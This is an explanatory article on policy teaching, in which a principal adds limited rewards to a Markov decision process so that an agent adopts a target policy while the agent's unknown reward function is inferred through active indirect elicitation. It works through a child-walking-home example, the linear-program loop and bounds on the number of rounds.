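# Teaching a desired policy to an agent whose reward function the principal does not know

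## The principal, the agent and what each knows

In policy teaching, a principal who cannot give an agent orders tries to induce a desired behavior by adding limited rewards to the agent's environment. Parents may want their child to come home after school instead of going to the park, a teacher may want a student to check answers before handing in homework, and a website operator may want users to contribute content instead of only reading it. The rewards might be television time, gold stars and a friendlier upload page, respectively. How much television time the parents should offer depends on how much the child likes the park, which they do not know.

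The principal is the party that wants the behaviour, and the agent is the party that acts. "Principal" comes from the economics of contracts, while the founding papers use the term "interested party". Haoqi Zhang first worked on the problem in a 2007 undergraduate thesis in computer science and economics at Harvard College. Two papers with the Harvard computer scientist David Parkes followed in July 2008. In the workshop paper *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the principal aims for one policy. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008), the principal instead looks for whichever policy would be worth most to it. Yiling Chen joined them for two more papers in 2009. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) has the same title as the thesis and returns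 to a single desired policy. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) presents a general framework for limited changes to an agent's surroundings, including incentives.

Economists had studied principals and agents for decades, but Zhang and Parkes describe that literature as dealing mainly with hidden actions, as when an employer cannot see whether an employee works hard. It also largely assumes that the principal knows what the agent wants. In policy teaching, the principal can see the agent's actions but does not know what the agent wants.

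### States, actions and values

The agent is modeled as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. It has a set S of states the agent can be in and a set A of actions. The transition probability P(s, a, s′) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, regardless of what happened before the agent reached s. The reward function R(s) gives the value to the agent of being in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it.

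A policy π is a rule that gives the action π(s) for each state. Its value function V is the expected sum of discounted rewards from a state onward:

V^π(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, π(s), s′) V^π(s′), summed over all next states s′.

The Q function differs in one place. It gives the value of taking some action a now, whatever the policy prescribes, and following the policy from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V^π(s′).

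A policy is optimal if in every state its own action has the highest Q value.

In the value-based paper's simulations, a child walks home across a grid of road squares, with a park on the way. A much smaller version with invented numbers shows the arithmetic. The child starts at school and at each step, say every half hour, chooses to be either at the park or at home next. Both choices are available everywhere, and the child does not return to school that day. Let γ be 0.5, and let the child's rewards be 0 for school, 2 for the park and 1 for home.

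Suppose the child always chooses the park. Then V(park) = 2 + 0.5 · V(park), so V(park) = 4. V(home) is 1 + 0.5 · 4 = 3, and V(school) is 0.5 · 4 = 2. If the child instead goes home for one step and then always chooses the park, the value from school is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, which is 0.5 lower. The child also loses 0.5 by doing this from either of the other two states, so always choosing the park is optimal. The parents' target policy, the one they want the child to follow, is to choose home in every state.

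### What the principal may offer

An incentive offer Δ(s) is an extra reward that the principal attaches to state s. The agent collects it on top of R(s) whenever it is there. Zhang and Parkes call an offer admissible if it meets two conditions. There are no punishments, so Δ(s) is at least 0 in every state. And the expected discounted spending, from the start state and under the target policy, is at most a budget Dmax. They compute the spending exactly as one computes a value function, with Δ in place of R:

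V_Δ(s) = Δ(s) + γ Σ P(s, π_T(s), s′) V_Δ(s′), with V_Δ(start) ≤ Dmax,

where π_T is the target policy. A single start state is no real restriction, since it can be a dummy state that leads at random to any number of true starting points.

If the parents have a budget of 2, they can offer the child 1.5 for every step at home. Home is then worth 2.5 a step to the child, and the park is still worth 2. Starting from school, always choosing home has a value of 2.5, while spending the first step in the park and every later step at home has a value of 2.25, so the child goes home. The parents' discounted spending is 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 + ... = 1.5, which is within the budget. An offer of 3 for home would also work, but it would cost 3, which exceeds the budget.

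Without the ban on fines, the parents could take 1.5 off the park's reward and spend nothing. The spending limit counts only what the agent would collect by following the target policy, so it would allow an enormous reward on the park, where a child following that policy never goes. The value-based paper of 2008 rules this out by also capping the offer in any one state at Δmax. Zhang and Parkes note that other definitions of admissibility would work as well, since their method does not depend on this one.

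### What the principal knows

The principal knows the decision process's states, actions, transition probabilities and γ, but not the agent's reward function R. It has observed the policy the agent follows when offered no incentives, and it knows its own target policy and budget.

The model assumes the principal knows the child's discount factor γ but not the child's rewards, which is odd because patience seems as private as how much the child likes the park. The value of γ makes no difference in the three-state example, because the child prefers the park to home at any γ. It matters a good deal on the grid, where a child who reaches the park long before home may pass it by if patient and stop there if not.

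The agent knows how its actions lead from state to state and what the current offer is. It need not be able to describe its own preferences. Zhang and Parkes require only that its behaviour in the long run be the best available given those preferences.

In the 2009 generalisation, Zhang and colleagues assume that the principal knows the agent's decision function, which turns preferences, capabilities and surroundings into decisions, but not the parameters that go into it. For a website, the parameters are how much the user likes each module on the page and how much time the user has to spend online. The decision function is that the user does whatever is best given these parameters, and the operator can add, remove or move modules within a template. The principal also does not know how the agent breaks ties. If the parents offer exactly 1 for home, the child values the two places equally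 and the parents cannot tell which one the child will choose, so a safe offer has to leave some margin.

In later papers, the principal has less information. *When the Agent Learns Too* (2023) studies a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. The principal sees only its own net reward and which option the agent picked. The agent is still learning what the options are worth.

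### Seven assumptions

The workshop paper of 2008 lists seven assumptions. Each shuts out some kinds of agent or some kinds of situation.

1. The sets of states and actions are finite. This excludes a continuous position or an exact time of day, unless the modeller cuts them into steps. With finite sets a reward function is just a list of numbers, one for each state, and the child's has three entries.

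2. The agent's reward in any state lies between −Rmax and Rmax. This excludes unlimited attachments. The principal has to know the bound, because the search for the agent's reward takes place inside it, and a bound that is too tight could leave the true reward outside. In the walking-home simulations Zhang and Parkes set it at twice the largest reward possible in the domain.

3. The agent can compute an optimal policy. This excludes agents that make mistakes or act from habit, and those that are still finding out what their actions do.

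4. The principal observes the agent's policy. This is more than it sounds, because a policy covers states that the agent never reaches. Parents who find the child in the park every afternoon have not seen whether the same child, once at home, would leave for the park.

5. Incentives add to rewards state by state, so that under an offer Δ the agent plans with R + Δ. This excludes a child for whom being paid to come home spoils coming home, and also one for whom the second hour of television is worth less than the first. The assumption does useful work besides, since it expresses the agent's liking for a state in the same unit as the offer.

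6. The agent's reward function persists from one offer to the next. This excludes a child who tires of the park, or who grows fond of home through spending time there.

7. The agent is myopically rational: it responds to the current offer and does not consider how its response will affect later ones. This excludes a child who stays in the park today in the hope of a better offer tomorrow.

Zhang and Parkes concede that the assumptions of optimal planning, persistent rewards and myopia are difficult to satisfy, but hold that mild violations, such as an agent that plans almost optimally or has almost constant preferences, are not a major problem. That is plausible, but the workshop paper does not analyze how much error from poor planning or changing preferences the method can tolerate. When the agent's policy is not observed, they suggest recording its paths through the states and approximating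 the reward function from those. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* extends the method to partial observations and to strategic agents.

Myopia is the hardest of these assumptions to accept in the paper's setting. The agent must act "repeatedly and relatively frequently" so that the principal can make several offers, and a child in that position would notice that refusing an offer can lead to a better one.

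### Why the principal does not ask

Preference elicitation is a way to learn what somebody wants by asking a series of direct questions, each of which narrows the range of possible preferences. It has had successes in combinatorial auctions (where bidders bid on bundles of goods) and in user interface design. Zhang and Parkes reject it for policy teaching, partly for practical reasons and partly because of the principal's standing.

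Questions about single states are hard to answer because, for example, a child can't easily say how much a particular stretch of road is worth apart from where it leads. Questions about whole policies avoid that difficulty, but the number of policies can be very large. Three states and two actions already allow eight. With 20 states and 5 actions, the size of the largest walking-home problems that Zhang and Parkes simulated, there are up to 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion, and the agent will have considered very few of them.

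The other reason is that questioning is intrusive. Zhang and Parkes argue that a principal who cannot impose actions on the agent has little reason to think it can make the agent sit through a burdensome interview. This is persuasive for an online shop and its customers, but less so for parents or teachers, who can easily ask questions. Neither 2008 paper compares asking the agent with watching it, so the case against direct questions rests only on argument.

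The principal can instead infer the agent's preferences from its behaviour. Economists have long done this under the name of revealed preference. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out a version for Markov decision processes called inverse reinforcement learning, which finds the reward functions that would make an observed policy optimal. Zhang and Parkes point out that these techniques are typically passive, because the observer watches an agent in a fixed environment and does nothing to produce new evidence.

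Passive observation is enough for apprenticeship learning, which Pieter Abbeel and Ng developed in 2004. A machine copies a human expert by using a reward function that fits the expert's behaviour, and almost any function that fits will work because the designer can install it in the machine. In policy teaching, the agent keeps its own rewards, so the principal must offer an incentive large enough to outweigh them. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a car buyer whose choice a five-dollar discount will not change. A seller who knew only the order of the buyer's preferences, and not their strength, might still offer that discount.

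By watching the child stay in the park for a hundred afternoons, the parents learn only what they learned on the first, that the park is worth at least as much to the child as home. If Rmax is 3, the difference between the two could be anything from 0 to 6, while a budget of 2 can overcome only a difference smaller than 2. The parents therefore do not know what to offer, or whether any offer within their budget would work. Suppose instead that they offer 1.5 for coming home. If the child comes home, the difference is at most 1.5, and the parents have what they wanted. If the child stays in the park, the difference is at least 1.5. Zhang and Parkes call this active indirect elicitation. It is indirect because the evidence is behaviour rather than answers to questions, and active because the principal changes the environment to obtain it. The aim is still the target policy and not a full account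 of the agent's preferences, so the parents can stop once the child comes home, even if they do not know the exact difference.

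## The elicitation loop, step by step

After each round, the principal knows which policy the agent followed and has to work out which reward functions could have led to it. Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning describes these reward functions with linear inequalities. Zhang and Parkes use the inequalities both to interpret what the agent did and to find an offer that would make it follow a different policy.

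The arithmetic is easiest to follow if the child makes only one choice. After school the child goes either to the park or home, and stays there for good. Each step is worth p to the child in the park and h at home. Both numbers lie between −1 and 1, so Rmax is 1, and γ is 0.5 as before. The parents see the child go to the park, but their target policy is for the child to go home.

### From a policy to inequalities

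Let P_a be a matrix with one row per state, in which row s lists the probabilities P(s, a, s′) of reaching each next state after action a. Let P_π be the matrix for a policy π, in which row s uses the action that π prescribes there. If V^π and R are columns with one number per state, the equation for the value function becomes

V^π = R + γ P_π V^π.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_π) V^π = R, where I is the identity matrix, and so

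V^π = (I − γP_π)^-1 R.

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. It equals the infinite sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + ..., and each entry is the discounted number of visits an agent starting in one state will make to another. A child who walks from school to the park and stays there makes one immediate visit to school and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 discounted visit to the park. The value of starting at school is therefore the school's reward plus p.

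An optimal policy's own action has the highest Q value in every state, so no single departure from it increases the agent's expected return. Checking single departures is also enough to verify that a policy π is optimal. Suppose none of them helps, and a plan departs from π several times. Dropping the last departure cannot make the agent worse off, and neither can dropping the one before it, and so on until only π is left. A plan that departs forever cannot beat π either, because discounting makes the far future negligible.

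Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts from this condition and cancels what the two sides have in common. Both Q values contain R(s), since the reward belongs to the state and not to the action, and both multiply what comes next by γ. What remains is a comparison of where the two actions lead: P_π V^π must be at least P_a V^π in every row. Substituting the formula for V^π gives the inverse-reinforcement-learning constraints:

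(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)^-1 R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The next state under the policy must be worth at least as much as the next state under any other action, if the agent follows the policy from then on.

For the child, a step in the park has value p + 0.5p + 0.25p + ... = 2p, and home likewise has value 2h. At school the policy leads to the park and the alternative leads home, so the constraint is 2p − 2h ≥ 0, or p ≥ h. In the other two states both actions lead to the same place, so the constraint is 0 ≥ 0. Only the difference x = p − h matters. Since p and h lie between −1 and 1, the parents know from the child's ordinary behaviour that x is between 0 and 2.

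In general there is one constraint for each state and each action that the policy does not choose there, so twenty states and five actions give 80 constraints. Since the transition probabilities are known, the matrices contain only known numbers, and every constraint is linear in the unknown rewards. Together with the bounds on the rewards, the constraints enclose a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents, with one dimension per state. For the child, the polytope is the half of the cube of all possible rewards for school, park and home that lies on one side of the plane p = h.

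Uninformative reward functions also satisfy these constraints. For example, a child with a reward of 0 in every state is indifferent to everything and has no reason to leave the park. If a reward function satisfies the constraints, so does the same function multiplied by ten, as long as it stays within the bounds. Because an offer has a definite size, the principal can use it to learn the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

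### The cheapest offer for a known reward

Suppose first that the principal knows R. It is then looking for an offer Δ such that the target policy π_T is optimal for R + Δ. Zhang and Parkes find the cheapest one with a linear program, a minimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast standard solvers exist:

minimise V_Δ(start)

subject to R_T = R + Δ,

(P_πT − P_a)(I − γP_πT)^-1 R_T ≥ ε for every action a other than the target's own,

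and Δ admissible.

V_Δ(start) is the expected discounted spending, as before, and R_T is the reward function that the agent plans with under the offer. The second constraint applies Ng and Russell's inequalities to the target policy, with a small positive number ε in place of 0. In each state, it excludes the action that the target policy prescribes, since no action can be better than itself by ε. Everything is linear because the target policy is fixed. The problem becomes much harder when the principal also has to choose the target policy.

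The number ε is the strictness margin. Suppose the child's true rewards are 0.8 for the park and −0.5 for home, so x is 1.3. The parents can attach an offer of d to home. An extra reward at school wouldn't influence the choice, since the child is at school either way, and an extra reward in the park would make the park more attractive. With ε = 0, the minimisation lowers the offer to exactly 1.3, leaving a tie between park and home. A linear program can't express the condition "strictly more than", so Zhang and Parkes require "at least ε more".

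Zhang and Parkes's two 2008 papers define the margin ε slightly differently. In the workshop paper's linear program, ε is a difference between the values of the next states. The value-based paper requires V(s) − Q(s, a) ≥ ε for each action the agent should reject, which is the same difference multiplied by γ. The second version is more convenient for the child example, because the gap in Q at school is 0.5 × (2(h + d) − 2p) = d − x. With ε = 0.1, the smallest sufficient offer is 1.4, compared with 1.35 under the first version. An ε of 0.1 is large, but it keeps the numbers readable. In their walking-home simulations, they set it to 0.01.

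As in the earlier example, offering d for every step at home costs the parents d in discounted spending, so an offer of 1.4 fits a budget of 2. With a budget of 1.2, the linear program has no solution, which means no admissible offer makes the child prefer home by the required margin.

### A policy that state rewards cannot strictly induce

A linear program of this kind can also fail for reasons unrelated to the budget. Zhang and Parkes give the example of a world with two states and two actions, stay and move, where the target policy is to stay in both states. Staying in each state is optimal only if that state is worth at least as much as the other, so the two must have equal rewards. But then the agent is indifferent between staying and moving. If the principal adds any reward to one state, the agent will move there from the other. The policy of always moving has the same problem, because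 it also requires each state to be worth at least as much as the other.

A teacher who wants a pupil to finish whichever of two exercises the pupil has started is in this position. Extra marks for one exercise draw the pupil away from the other, and extra marks for both cancel out. A bonus for not switching would work, but it rewards an action. Zhang and Parkes point out that if rewards can depend on both the state and the action, every policy has a reward function that strictly supports it, such as one that gives 1 for each action the policy prescribes and 0 for the rest. They consider this extension trivial. A later paper by Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, lets the teacher add bonuses to certain actions or penalise them.

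### The loop for an unknown reward

When the principal does not know R, it can treat R as another unknown instead of putting its values into the linear program. Zhang and Parkes do this in a loop, and they now accept any admissible offer that strictly induces the target policy, even if it is not the cheapest. The loop runs as follows, with a hat marking a specific value that the principal has picked.

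1. The principal lists what it knows about R. The list contains the constraints for the policy that the agent follows without incentives, and the bounds −Rmax and Rmax on every reward.

2. It adds what a successful offer would look like. R_T = R + Δ must satisfy the target policy's constraints with margin ε, and Δ must be admissible. At this point R, Δ and R_T are all unknown.

3. It searches for specific values R̂, Δ̂ and R̂_T that satisfy everything on the list. R̂ is its guess at the agent's reward function, and Δ̂ is an offer that would work if the guess were right.

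4. If no such values exist, it stops and reports FAILURE.

5. Otherwise it announces the offer Δ̂ and observes the policy π′ that the agent now follows.

6. If π′ is the target policy, it stops and keeps the offer.

7. If π′ is any other policy, it adds the constraints that π′ implies and goes back to step 3.

The constraints in step 7 are Ng and Russell's again, except that the agent was planning with R + Δ̂ when it chose π′:

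(P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)^-1 (R + Δ̂) ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here Δ̂ is an offer the principal has already made, so its values are known and R is the only unknown. The constraint is therefore linear in R, and the set of possible rewards stays convex after any number of rounds. Each offer replaces the previous one, so the agent's earlier responses do not add up to a larger reward but stay on the list as separate pieces of evidence. For example, when the child refuses an offer of d for each step at home, the new constraint is p ≥ h + d, so x is at least d.

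Step 2 restricts the principal's guesses to reward functions that some admissible offer could overcome, which prevents offers that have no chance. If the parents' budget is 1.2 and ε is 0.1, they never consider the possibility that x is 1.6, even though nothing they have seen excludes it, because no offer within their budget would work on such a child. Step 3 doesn't specify how the principal should pick among the remaining guesses. That choice greatly affects the loop's speed but not its correctness.

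### Responses that are neither the old policy nor the target

An agent may choose a policy that is neither its old one nor the target. For example, suppose a child can get home from school in two steps, either by the road, which gives reward r, or through the park, where the child may also stay. At first, the child goes to the park and stays there. The parents want the child to take the road home. They guess that the child likes the road a little better than the park. If so, offering a reward only for reaching home should be enough.

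Suppose the child responds by walking through the park and then going home. Leaving the park implies that h plus the offer is at least p, and choosing the park over the road on the way implies that p is at least r. From the second inequality, the parents learn that raising the offer for home will never keep this child out of the park, since the child reaches home just as soon by either route. They will have to offer some of the money for taking the road.

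Zhang and Parkes count this as an advantage over direct questioning, where an answer typically yields a single inequality. An observed policy yields one inequality for every alternative the agent passed over. Many of these may repeat what the principal already knew, so the advantage is easy to overstate. In the one-choice version of the example, each response yields exactly one useful inequality.

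### Why a wrong guess does not come back

Suppose the principal guesses R̂ and offers Δ̂, and the agent responds with some policy π′ other than the target. The principal chose Δ̂ to make the target the only optimal policy for R̂ + Δ̂, so an agent with reward function R̂ would have followed the target. Since π′ is not optimal for R̂ + Δ̂, R̂ violates the constraints just added for π′, and the principal can never guess R̂ again. This argument requires a strictness margin. Without one, π′ and the target policy might be equally good under R̂ + Δ̂, so the agent could choose π′ without contradicting the guess, and the principal might repeat the same offer forever.

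Because of the margin, the agent's refusal rules out reward functions close to the guess as well as the guess itself. Suppose every state's reward differs from the guess by less than δ. The agent collects one reward per step, so the value of any fixed policy differs by less than δ + γδ + γ²δ + ... = δ/(1 − γ). The gap between the Q values of two actions is γ times a difference of two such values, so it shifts by less than 2γδ/(1 − γ). If δ is ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), that shift is less than ε. A gap that was at least ε therefore stays above 0, and the target policy is still the only optimal one under all of these reward functions.

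Zhang and Parkes describe the removed region as an open hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) with sides of length 2δ, centred on the guess. For the child, γ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, so δ = 0.05. Raising the reward for the park by almost 0.05 and lowering the reward for home by almost 0.05 moves x up by almost 0.1. If the guess is x = 0.9 and the child refuses an offer of 1, the refusal therefore rules out every x below 1, which agrees with the direct calculation that a refusal of 1 implies x ≥ 1.

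The true reward function R is never ruled out, provided the agent plans without mistakes and its rewards do not change between rounds. The agent plans with R + Δ̂, so its behaviour is optimal for R + Δ̂, and R therefore satisfies every constraint that this behaviour adds. A single mistake by the agent can rule out R permanently, because the loop never removes a constraint.

The refusals must eventually stop, because each one removes a region of fixed size from a bounded space. The workshop paper states this as a theorem but omits the proof for lack of space, and the hypercube argument comes from the value-based paper's proof for its own problem. *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012), a later paper on a principal that wants to keep its costs down, describes the method as finding the incentives in a finite but unknown number of episodes. The principal can calculate an upper limit on the number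 of refusals in advance, but the actual number depends on what the agent wants.

### Two runs with the child

Suppose the true x is 1.3 and the budget is 2. The parents know that x is between 0 and 2, and they plan to halve this interval with each offer. They first offer 1 for each step at home. This offer corresponds to a guess of x = 0.9, since an offer has to exceed the guess by the margin of 0.1. One reward function consistent with this guess is 0.45 for the park, −0.45 for home and 0 for school. The child would get 0.8 in the park and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 at home, so the child goes to the park. The parents conclude that x is at least 1.

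The parents offer 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2, based on a guess of 1.4. Home is now worth −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 per step to the child, and the park is still worth 0.8, so the child goes home. The parents stop after two rounds with an offer that works and costs them 1.5, knowing that x lies between 1 and 1.5.

Now let the budget be 1.2. The parents again start with an offer of 1, and the child refuses it. An offer of 1.5 would now exceed the budget. The next guess must be at least 1, the largest offer the child has refused, and at most 1.1, the largest x that the budget could overcome by the full margin. The parents guess 1.1 and offer 1.2, their whole budget. Home is then worth 0.7 to the child, still less than the park's 0.8, so the child goes to the park. The next guess would have to be at least 1.2 and at most 1.1. No guess can satisfy both, so the parents correctly report FAILURE, since the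 child would need an offer above 1.3.

| Budget | Round | Guess of x | Offer for home | Child goes to | x lies in | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | park | [1, 2] | new guess |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.5 | home | [1, 1.5] | stop, keep the offer |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | park | [1, 2] | new guess |
| 1.2 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | park | [1.2, 2] | FAILURE |

Instead of halving the interval, the parents could have offered the entire budget first and settled the matter in one round. The child would have come home at a cost of 2 if the budget were 2, and would have refused if it were 1.2, leading straight to FAILURE. This works because money can help only at home, so offering the whole budget there is the strongest possible offer. On the route with a road and a park, the parents must divide the budget between the road and home, and a division that suits one child will be wrong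 for another. No single offer is strongest, so the principal has to learn something about the agent's rewards to divide the money well.

### Stopping without knowing the reward

In the first run, the parents' final guess was x = 1.4, but the true value was 1.3. Their offer still worked because any offer above 1.3 would have. The loop compares the agent's policy with the target and never checks the guess, so the principal may finish with an offer that works but a wrong idea of what the agent wants.

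A success also does not rule out the guess. When the child accepts 1.5, the new inequality is x ≤ 1.5, which both the guess of 1.4 and the true value satisfy. Zhang and Parkes point out that this causes a difficulty for their value-based method. A principal looking for the most valuable policy cannot stop when the agent behaves as expected, because the agent's true reward might allow a better policy. It has to record its best offer so far and keep searching. A principal with one fixed target policy can stop once the agent adopts it, unless it also wants to find a smaller incentive that works.

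The parents in the first run may well want to keep looking for a lower offer, since they are paying 1.5 when 1.4 would have met the margin. They could try 1.25, which the child would refuse, and then 1.375, which the child would accept. The basic loop does not include this further search. The parents also cannot learn p and h separately from the loop, because every response depends only on the difference between them.

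### What FAILURE proves

Suppose that some admissible offer would make the agent prefer the target policy by at least ε. Then the true reward function, paired with that offer, satisfies every condition from steps 1 and 2. The agent's responses never rule out the true reward function, so in every round the search in step 3 finds a pair, though not necessarily this one. The principal therefore reports FAILURE only if no admissible offer induces the target policy with margin ε.

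The proof does not cover offers that would succeed by less than the margin ε. Suppose a child has x = 1.15 and the parents have a budget of 1.2 and a margin of 0.1. An offer of 1.2 would bring the child home, but no admissible offer beats the park by 0.1. Parents who offer 1 and then 1.2 succeed by luck. Parents who first guess that x is 1.02 and offer 1.12 are refused and conclude that x is at least 1.12. They can overcome an x of at most 1.1 with the full margin, so they give up. A smaller ε narrows the gap but also shrinks the region that each refusal removes, so the loop may need more rounds.

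The loop can also return FAILURE before the principal makes the first offer. If the target policy is to stay in both states of the stay-or-move world, no reward function passes step 2, so the principal learns that incentives on states cannot help, whatever the agent's reward function is. The loop also fails at this point if the budget is too small to overcome even the most favourable reward function that fits the agent's ordinary behaviour.

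The proof assumes that the child's true rewards are on the list the parents start from. Suppose the parents believe that the child's rewards lie between −0.5 and 0.5, when the park is really worth 0.8. They then take x to be at most 1. After the child refuses an offer of 1, the only possibility left on their list is x = 1 exactly. If they offer 1.1 on that guess, the child refuses again and they report FAILURE, although an offer of 1.5 would have worked and was within their budget of 2. They cannot tell from the child's behaviour that the bound, not the budget, was wrong. A principal that is unsure of Rmax does better to set it too high, since this adds guesses to the list without removing the true one.

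### The same loop with other agents and other changes

Little in the argument is specific to incentives or Markov decision processes. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues give the loop for any agent whose decision rule the principal knows except for some parameters. In each round, the principal picks candidate parameters and a change to the environment, makes the change, and adds the agent's decision to a history. Every later candidate must be consistent with the whole history. The loop stops when the result is worth at least some threshold to the principal, and reports FAILURE when no candidate is left. If the result is worth 1 when the agent makes the target decision and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 1, this is the loop for a single target policy.

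The principal now guards against ties by assuming that an indifferent agent will pick whichever of its best decisions suits the principal least. Zhang and colleagues also replace the margin in value with a robustness requirement, under which the agent's decision must stay the same for all parameters inside a small cube around the candidate. A refusal then removes the whole cube directly.

In their worked case, the agent solves a linear program to choose the amounts of each task that minimise total cost. Part of each task's cost is internal to the agent and unknown, and part comes from the environment, where the principal can change it. For example, a clerk who has to fill eight hours with filing or phone calls might spend all eight on filing. An hour of filing must then have a total cost no higher than an hour of calls. If the manager lowers the cost of an hour of calls by d and the clerk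 still only files, an hour of calls must originally have cost at least d more than an hour of filing. This is the same inequality that the parents obtained from the child.

The principal can also change which actions are available or where they lead. In the workshop paper, Zhang and Parkes note that the loop needs little modification for this, provided the change has exactly the effect the principal intended. The principal writes the constraints for the altered environment, and R is still the only unknown in them. Some changes are useless, but the loop avoids them without any special rule. Suppose the parents arrange for the park to close after one step, so that a child who goes there must then go home. Going to the park is then worth p + h to the child and going home is worth 2h, so the child still prefers the park whenever p is greater than h. The park remains at least as good as home under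 every reward function that fits the child's earlier behaviour, so no guess in step 3 can be paired with this change, and the parents never try it.

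## How many rounds the loop needs

Both runs with the child ended after two rounds, but the child has only one choice to make. An agent that moves among sixteen states may need a different bonus in each, so the principal can guess wrong in many more ways. The number of rounds depends on how much of the consistent set each refusal removes. Every refusal removes at least a small cube around the guess, which limits the number of rounds, but that limit is extremely high. If the principal guesses the centre of the set, each refusal removes more than a third of it, which lowers the limit to a few hundred rounds.

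### Counting cubes

Each refusal rules out every reward function within δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) of the guess, so any two refuted guesses differ by at least δ in some state. We can divide the space of possible rewards, which run from −Rmax to Rmax in each state, into cubic cells with sides of length δ. Two reward functions in the same cell differ by less than δ in every state (if each shared face belongs to only one of the cells that meet there), so no cell can contain two refuted guesses. There are about (2Rmax/δ)^|S| cells, where |S| is the number of states, and the agent can refuse no more offers than that before one succeeds or the principal runs out of guesses and reports FAILURE.

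The argument works for any rule for picking guesses, even a deliberately bad one, and the parameter space does not need to be convex. In *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent*, Zhang and colleagues apply it to parameter spaces made up of several separate pieces. They also treat the simpler case of an agent with a finite number of possible types. If a website operator knows that a visitor is one of 50 types, each refusal rules out at least the type the operator guessed, so a search for one target decision takes at most 50 rounds.

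For the child, δ is 0.05, which makes 40 cells along each of three dimensions, or 64,000 in all, but the loop needs far fewer rounds than that. Suppose the parents use the slowest sensible rule and always guess the smallest difference x that is still possible. Their offers are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, and a child with x = 1.3 comes home by the fourteenth offer at the latest. The cell count is far too high because it is based on each refusal ruling out only one cell, whereas refusing an offer of 1 rules out every pair of rewards with x below 1.

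With more states, the count becomes useless as a forecast. With 16 states, Rmax = 1, and the walking-home simulations' values of γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, δ is about 0.0021. Zhang and Parkes measure the problem's size by (Rmax/δ)^|S|, the number of cubes with sides 2δ that fit side by side in the reward space. Here that is about 467^16, or 5 × 10^42. The strict limit on refusals is larger still, about 3 × 10^47, because a new guess can lie just outside an earlier cube, so the cleared cubes can overlap.

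### Guessing the centroid

The 2008 workshop paper gives a much lower limit on the number of rounds for a principal that picks its guesses well. The guesses that remain possible always form a convex set, because every condition on them is linear. The centroid of this set is the point where a solid of the same shape and uniform density would balance. For a triangle, it is the average of the three corners.

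If the principal guesses the centroid and the agent refuses the offer, the new inequalities leave a smaller convex set that excludes the centroid. Because this set is convex, some flat surface through the centroid has the whole set on one side, so the refusal rules out everything on the other side. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that a flat cut through the centroid of a convex body, in any number of dimensions, leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side. Each refusal therefore removes at least that fraction of the remaining guesses by volume.

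The worst case in Grünbaum's theorem is a cone. The centroid of a three-dimensional cone lies a quarter of the way up from the base, so a cut through it parallel to the base leaves a tip with three quarters of the height and (3/4)³ ≈ 42% of the volume. In n dimensions the tip keeps (n/(n + 1))^n of the volume, which falls towards 1/e as n grows.

After each refusal, at most 1 − 1/e = 63% of the volume is left. The reward space starts with the volume of (Rmax/δ)^|S| cubes, so the remaining volume falls below that of a single cube after

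|S| log_b(Rmax/δ) rounds, with b = 1/(1 − 1/e) ≈ 1.58.

Zhang and Parkes give this as the upper limit on the number of rounds, which is about 214 for the example with 16 states. The limit grows in proportion to the number of states but only slowly as ε shrinks. Halving ε adds 24 rounds, although it multiplies the number of cubes by 2^16, or 65,536. The limit is higher for a patient agent, because rewards far in the future weigh more in its choices and each refusal clears a smaller cube. With γ = 0.99 it is about 345 rounds.

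These figures use the margin on Q values. With the workshop paper's margin, the cleared cube is smaller by a factor of γ, which raises 214 to 227.

### The centroid rule with the child

Suppose the margin is now tiny, so the parents' offer practically equals their guess of x. The true x is still 1.3 and the budget is 2. The parents can ignore the school's reward and plot the remaining guesses in a plane, with the rewards for the park (p) and for home (h) as axes. Since p is at least h, the guesses fill a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1).

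In each round, the parents offer the value of x = p − h at the centroid of the current triangle, which is the average of its values at the corners. The first triangle has x = 0, 0 and 2 at its corners, so they offer 2/3, and the child refuses. The corners of the new triangle have x = 2/3, 2/3 and 2, so they offer 10/9, and the child refuses again. The next corners have x = 10/9, 10/9 and 2, so the third offer is 38/27, or about 1.407, and the child comes home.

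| Round | x lies in | Offer for home | Child goes to | Area left, as a share of the first triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 0.667 | park | 4/9 |
| 2 | [0.667, 2] | 1.111 | park | 16/81 |
| 3 | [1.111, 2] | 1.407 | home | stop, keep the offer |

Each refusal leaves a triangle with sides two thirds as long as before, and therefore 4/9 of the area. Each refusal thus removes 5/9 of the area, or 56%, well above the guaranteed 37%.

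When the parents halved the interval for x, they needed only two rounds. The centroid rule starts lower because many pairs of p and h have a small difference, while only one pair has a difference of 2. If the parents tracked only x, the two rules would be the same, because the centroid of an interval is its midpoint. Volume is only a measure of progress here, so the bound holds for every child and does not require the parents to think all pairs equally likely.

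### Finding the centroid by sampling

Computing the centroid of the child's triangle takes one line of arithmetic, but hardly anyone expects a fast exact method to exist for polytopes in general. Luis Rademacher proved in 2007 that computing the exact centroid of a polytope from its inequalities is #P-hard, which means that a fast method would also give a fast way to count all the solutions of any logical formula.

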